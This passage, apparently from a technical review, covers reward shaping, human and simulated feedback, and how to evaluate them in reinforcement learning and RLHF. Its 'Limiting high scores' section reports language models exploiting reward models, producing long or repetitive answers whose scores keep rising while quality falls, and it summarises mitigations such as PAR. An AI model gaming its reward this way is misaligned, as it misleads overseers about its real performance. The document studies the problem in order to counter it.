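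Rewarding progress can increase exploration because a useful step earns a reward even if the solution later goes wrong. Rewarding only the final answer would discourage every step of that solution.

Each progress reward is a change in potential, where the potential is the prover's chance of success, but the method lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping. If the model added up future progress, the terms would cancel and leave only the outcome and a constant. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own progress, much as TAMER ignores future approval. A step can therefore earn reward because it helps the prover, even if the learning model cannot use it. For this reason, their analysis requires that the prover and the learning model not differ too much in which steps help them.

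*SHAPE* (2026) uses potentials to find the advantage of each segment of a solution, then divides that advantage among the segment's tokens according to how uncertain the model was about each one. *ARCA* (2026) describes PSPO, which uses potential-based shaping to turn the final outcome into token rewards without changing which policy is best.

*ProbePO* (2026) estimates the expected reward at a few points within an answer and uses these estimates to credit the segments between them. In one example, three segments received advantages of 0.34, −0.41 and 0.72 with a sample size of 8, but 0.41, −0.10 and 0.53 with a sample size of 32. The larger sample reduced the middle segment's penalty by about three quarters. Measuring progress precisely can therefore take a lot of extra computation.

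### Limiting high scores

Better credit assignment does not correct a wrong score, and it may help a model exploit the reward model sooner, a risk that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Language models that exploit the reward model often produce long or repetitive answers that score well but people would not prefer.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, reduce the incentive to chase very high scores. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score r with the score r₀ of an answer from the starting model:

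reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r₀)))

The reward is the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that a judge would prefer the new answer to the old one. If the two answers have equal scores, the reward is 0.5. A lead of 2 raises it to 0.88, but increasing the lead from 8 to 10 adds only 0.0003. The language model learns quickly at first and then gains little reward from raising the score further.

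PAR also changes which policies are best. A model whose lead is 10 half the time and −2 the other half has a higher average score than one whose lead is always 2. Under PAR, the first model's average reward is 0.56 and the second's is 0.88. This reversal is appropriate if very high scores are usually errors, but would be a drawback if they reflected exceptional answers.

Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO, using several methods to limit reward exploitation. After one pass through the training data, an AI judge compared the resulting answers with the starting model's, adjusting for length.

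| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score kept within one standard deviation of the average | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a formula like PAR's | 47.6% |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The original score kept rising while the answers got worse. The weak KL penalty in these runs (0.005) may be part of the reason. In a separate test, raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward model's scores but improved the win rate. A designer should therefore try a stronger penalty before concluding that the score needs transforming.

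The current version of the paper covers more models and algorithms. With PPO, PAR prevented a collapse in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B, but made little difference to Qwen3-4B, which stayed stable without it. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues think this is because PAR works mainly by keeping rewards small enough for a critic to predict.

PAR had only a limited effect on the best model saved during training. It mostly kept the model good for longer, so the designer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment. In these experiments, the win rate was still high when the PAR reward levelled off, so the designer could use the levelling off as a signal to stop. The original score kept rising after the answers had begun to get worse, so its curve could not be used in this way.

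## Testing whether the feedback helped

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, a language model's training score kept rising while its answers got worse. To know whether feedback helped, a designer therefore needs a measure that the agent did not train on. If the shaping reward was added to the task reward, that measure is the task reward alone. If a learned reward replaced the task reward, Bahrpeyma recommends an independent standard, such as human judgements held back from training.

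A test can go in this order:

1. Choose the measure of success and the length of training before looking at any results.
2. Log the task reward and the shaping reward separately throughout training.
3. At regular intervals, pause learning and run test episodes with the trainer absent and the feedback model switched off. Score them by task reward alone.
4. Train other agents for comparison, with equal effort spent on tuning each.
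5. Repeat with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and different trainers.
6. Repeat with deliberately bad feedback.
7. Add up the time that people spent.

Switching off the feedback model, Ĥ, during testing matters most with action biasing and control sharing, because the good moves may come from Ĥ while the agent's own Q-values are still poor. If the finished agent will keep using Ĥ, the designer should test it with and without Ĥ.

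### Which agents to compare

| Comparison agent | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| Same learner, no feedback | Whether the feedback helped |
| Feedback alone, no task reward | Whether combining the two was worthwhile |
| Hand-written dense reward | Whether a person was needed, or a formula would have done |
| Same method with its feedback model frozen | Whether continued updates helped |

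Bahrpeyma recommends the last comparison for any shaping reward that changes during training, along with a comparison against the best fixed potential.

Tuning can also distort the result. If a designer tries six weights for the feedback and reports the best run, its score may be partly due to luck. It is safer to choose the weight on one set of seeds and report results on another. Bahrpeyma also warns about tasks that researchers made sparse by deleting a dense reward. The environment may still change smoothly as the agent approaches the goal, which makes a potential easier to learn than in a task that was always sparse.

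### Four measures that can disagree

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of test episodes in which an agent succeeds, averaged over ten agents per method. In methods that use a trainer, each agent has a different one.

| Method | After ¼ of training | After ½ | After ¾ | At the end | Average of the four | Agents ending at 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 5 | 30 | 75 | 90 | 50 | 10 of 10 |
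| Method A | 60 | 70 | 72 | 74 | 69 | 2 of 10 |
| Method B | 30 | 65 | 85 | 92 | 68 | 8 of 10 |

Method A learns fastest at first and has the highest average over training. Method B has the best final performance. But with method B, eight agents end at 100% and two at 60%, so a designer who can't risk a failure might prefer no feedback.

Early learning speed matters when practice takes a lot of time or money, as on a real robot. Total reward during training matters when the agent does useful work while it learns. Final performance matters when training takes little time or money and the agent will then work for a long time. The share of trainers who get the agent to a set level of performance matters when the designer cannot choose the trainer.

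Total reward also depends on when training stops. If each agent in the table ran for twice as long and kept its final success rate for the added time, method A would average about 72% and method B 80%.

Final performance can't show whether feedback helped if every agent eventually learns the task. Q-learning always found an optimal policy on the Pac-Man boards used by Cederborg and colleagues, so they compared average scores over 1,000 games of learning. They measured each score with the agent taking its highest-valued action, without random exploratory moves.

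### Counting trainers as well as runs

Cederborg and colleagues trained 30 agents on each volunteer's feedback. They give a 95% confidence interval of ±4 points for the average score of these 780 runs on the harder board. That interval treats all the runs as independent, although each volunteer's 30 agents learned from the same feedback.

The standard deviation was 56.9 with volunteers and 36.6 without a trainer, so much of the spread probably came from differences between volunteers. A rough correction that treats the 26 volunteers as the sample widens the interval to about ±17. The volunteers' 41-point lead over the simulated trainer still holds after this correction, but a 10-point lead would not have. Running more seeds makes the estimate for each trainer more precise, but learning how the method works for people in general requires more trainers.

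The volunteers all judged the same recorded moves, so none had an easier agent to judge. In live training, a good trainer's agent soon reaches different situations from a poor trainer's, which makes it harder to tell why their results differ.

### Testing with bad feedback

A designer who claims that a method tolerates mistakes should test it with feedback that is random, reversed, or consistently wrong about one situation. Different methods should respond differently:

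| Method | Expected result with bad feedback |
|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Learning may be slower, but the best policy stays the same |
| Feedback that biases choices and fades | Poor performance at first, then recovery |
| Feedback added to the reward at a constant weight | The agent may never recover |
| Reward replacement | The agent learns what the bad trainer approves of |

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, tested the third case in Mountain Car. The task reward was −1 per step. A simulated trainer added 1 when the car accelerated in its direction of travel, which is the right policy, and subtracted 1 otherwise. The researchers created 36 trainers by varying accuracy and the share of steps judged from 0% to 100%, and ran each trainer 100 times. A little accurate feedback helped a lot,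 but performance fell quickly as accuracy dropped, with the largest effect at 40%.

This follows from the average rewards. If a trainer judges each step correctly with probability p, the right action earns 2p − 2 on average and the wrong one earns −2p. These averages are −0.4 and −1.6 at 80% accuracy, but −1.2 and −0.8 at 40%, so at 40% the wrong action earns more. At that accuracy, with the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, a car that always accelerates against its direction of travel has a return of −8, while a 100-step drive to the goal has a return of about −12. The best policy is to stay in the valley, so longer training would not help.

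If an agent has not recovered from bad advice by the end of a run, a guarantee about the best policy may still hold, because the agent may only need more time. In a small task, the designer can check whether it holds by calculating the best policy for the combined reward and scoring that policy by the task reward. Recovery in one test doesn't prove the guarantee. Dynamic potential-based advice did well in its original tests despite the error in its proof, and PIES recovered from bad advice with a fading schedule that its designers had chosen for that advice.

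### Why researchers simulate trainers

Bignold and colleagues' 3,600 runs with simulated trainers would have taken a person 480 hours at eight minutes per run, the length of Knox and Stone's live sessions in Mountain Car. Simulated trainers also make a comparison repeatable because they start each run in the same state, whereas a person who trains several agents learns about the task and gets tired.

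Bignold and colleagues list seven human characteristics that a simulation might include: accuracy, availability, changing goals, a preference for praise or punishment, preconceptions about the agent, limited knowledge, and delay. Their own experiment covers the first two. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) takes the accuracy and frequency of its "realistic" trainer from tests with people. Its "pessimistic" trainer gives no advice, so it tests the effect of having no trainer rather than a bad one.

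Most simulated trainers calculate their feedback from the task reward. Unlike human trainers, they never misunderstand the task or stop praising good behaviour because they have got used to it. Their feedback also can't reflect anything good that the reward omits.

### Benchmarks with imperfect judges

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated judges that compare pairs of clips. Each judge except the first imitates one human weakness.

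| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, so it makes more mistakes when the totals are close |
| Mistake | Reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the right one is |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls it a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | Multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for every step it lies before the end of the clip |

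Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake judges, which can give wrong answers. Skipped questions and ties did less harm. On the harder walking task, feedback that included them was more useful than the oracle's, perhaps because the oracle must choose a winner even when two clips are almost equally good.

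For the walking tasks, the benchmark divides an agent's return by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. This works only when returns are positive. In Mountain Car, an agent that took 200 steps would look twice as good as one that took 100, because the ratio of their returns is −200 / −100 = 2. Lee and colleagues also report the interquartile mean of ten runs, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. That limits the effect of an unlucky seed, but it would hide trainers for whom a method fails. In the invented table, method B's interquartile mean at the end is 100%.

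B-Pref's mistake judge makes errors at random, and later work criticises these errors as too easy to filter out. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces judges whose errors depend on what happens in the clips. If a judge never notices that a robot's feet are slipping, for example, its wrong answers agree with each other, so a program that looks for answers that don't fit the rest will miss them.

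Experiments still commonly use a perfect judge in place of people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does so in all its main experiments and tries human answers only in an appendix. It suggests that disagreement among the people who answered may be difficult for its algorithms to capture.

### How simulated trainers compare with people

People have sometimes taught better than simulated trainers, as Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers did. Christiano and colleagues found that human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, depending on the robot task. On one task, a four-legged robot learned significantly better from people, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The evidence is thin, since each human result came from a single run and one of the authors gave the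 feedback on two tasks.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger test with about 100 paid crowd workers. The agents learned from fixed sets of recorded behaviour, using the task reward, a reward learned from a perfect simulated judge, or one learned from the workers' comparisons. The table shows averages for one of the learning algorithms. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, except in driving, where they are success rates.

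| Tasks | Task reward | Simulated judge | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| Driving | 70% | 63% | 71% |

Agents trained on the workers' answers also scored higher on average than those trained on the simulated judge's in all five Atari games tested, but the differences were tiny in Pong, Enduro and Boxing, and each result averages only three seeds. The workers' answers were more reliable than an untrained crowd's because Yuan and colleagues showed the workers examples and discarded answers from those who failed accuracy checks. In one driving task, these steps raised agreement with experts to 98%.

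In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020), agents with 11 human trainers did not differ significantly from agents with a simulated one (p = 0.40). A study this small could easily miss a real difference. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites other experiments in which human and simulated trainers gave different results.

Differences between people are also hard to simulate. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, prove guarantees for a method that learns from ratings, assuming the trainer makes no errors. The eight people in their study often gave different ratings to behaviour with similar returns. The method still did better than an earlier one, which is evidence that it can work outside the conditions of the proof.

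Feedback methods still need to be tested with people, even when language models can simulate users. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users of a cooking assistant reproduced many differences between real users but spoke to the assistant much more often. A feedback method tested on such users could receive far more feedback than people would give.

A designer can use simulated trainers to find faults and rule out weak methods, then test the remaining ones with people. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a new interface for comparing groups of clips this way. The interface did better than pairwise comparison in simulation, and a user study confirmed the result.

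### Can users tell whether their feedback helped?

Someone who trains a robot at home will probably judge an update by watching the robot. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people do this. Their 280 online participants trained an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava, and knew how many points each ball, lava square and step was worth.

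In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected the moves they disagreed with. The program then proposed whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with their corrections. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose one. The "same" group saw them on the board where they had just corrected the agent, the "random" group on a random board, and the "contrast" group on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no demonstration and received every update automatically.

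In the control group, updates improved the score on the corrected board 74% of the time, but improved the average over 18 boards only 65% of the time. When an update did not improve this average, the control group correctly kept the old policy in 42.0% of cases, less often than random guessing would, while the contrast group did so in 72.7%. The contrast group's final agents averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 in the random group and 8.11 in the control group.

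The same group was better at judging performance on the corrected board, and they agreed more strongly that the demonstrations had shown them how their feedback changed the agent. Designers therefore should not take users' satisfaction as evidence that the feedback worked.

The program needed the true score of both policies on every board to choose the contrast board. A designer with that information can calculate which policy is better without asking anyone. A designer without a task reward could show situations in which the two policies choose different actions, but Solomon and colleagues did not test this. Their agent also switched between ready-made policies, so its behaviour may have changed more abruptly than that of an agent that learns gradually.

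### Counting the person's time

Researchers usually plot performance against environment steps, which leaves out the time people spend giving feedback. Suppose half an hour of feedback saves an agent 200,000 steps. A real robot that takes 10 steps per second would need 5.6 hours for those steps, so the feedback saves a lot of time. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second would need only 3 minutes and 20 seconds, and it could have run 1.8 million steps during the half hour of feedback.

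The feedback pays for itself if:

hours of human time × hourly pay < steps saved per agent × cost per step × number of agents

Solomon and colleagues paid £7 an hour, so half an hour of feedback costs £3.50. If the robot costs £10 an hour to run, the feedback saves £56 on the first agent. If the simulator costs £1 an hour, the feedback saves about 6p per agent, so the designer would have to reuse it for 63 agents to break even. Reuse works only if the feedback still suits the new agents, which is doubtful when trainers judge each agent against its own past behaviour.

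Human time also includes instructions, practice, breaks and the sessions of people whose data the designer discards. Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people to obtain 280 usable results. At the median of 25 minutes each, the 308 sessions come to about 128 hours and £900, before bonuses.

The comparison agents also require human time, because someone has to write the dense reward. In Booth and colleagues' study, people had an hour to do this. A fair test would give one person an hour to write a reward and another an hour to give feedback, then compare the two resulting agents on the task reward.
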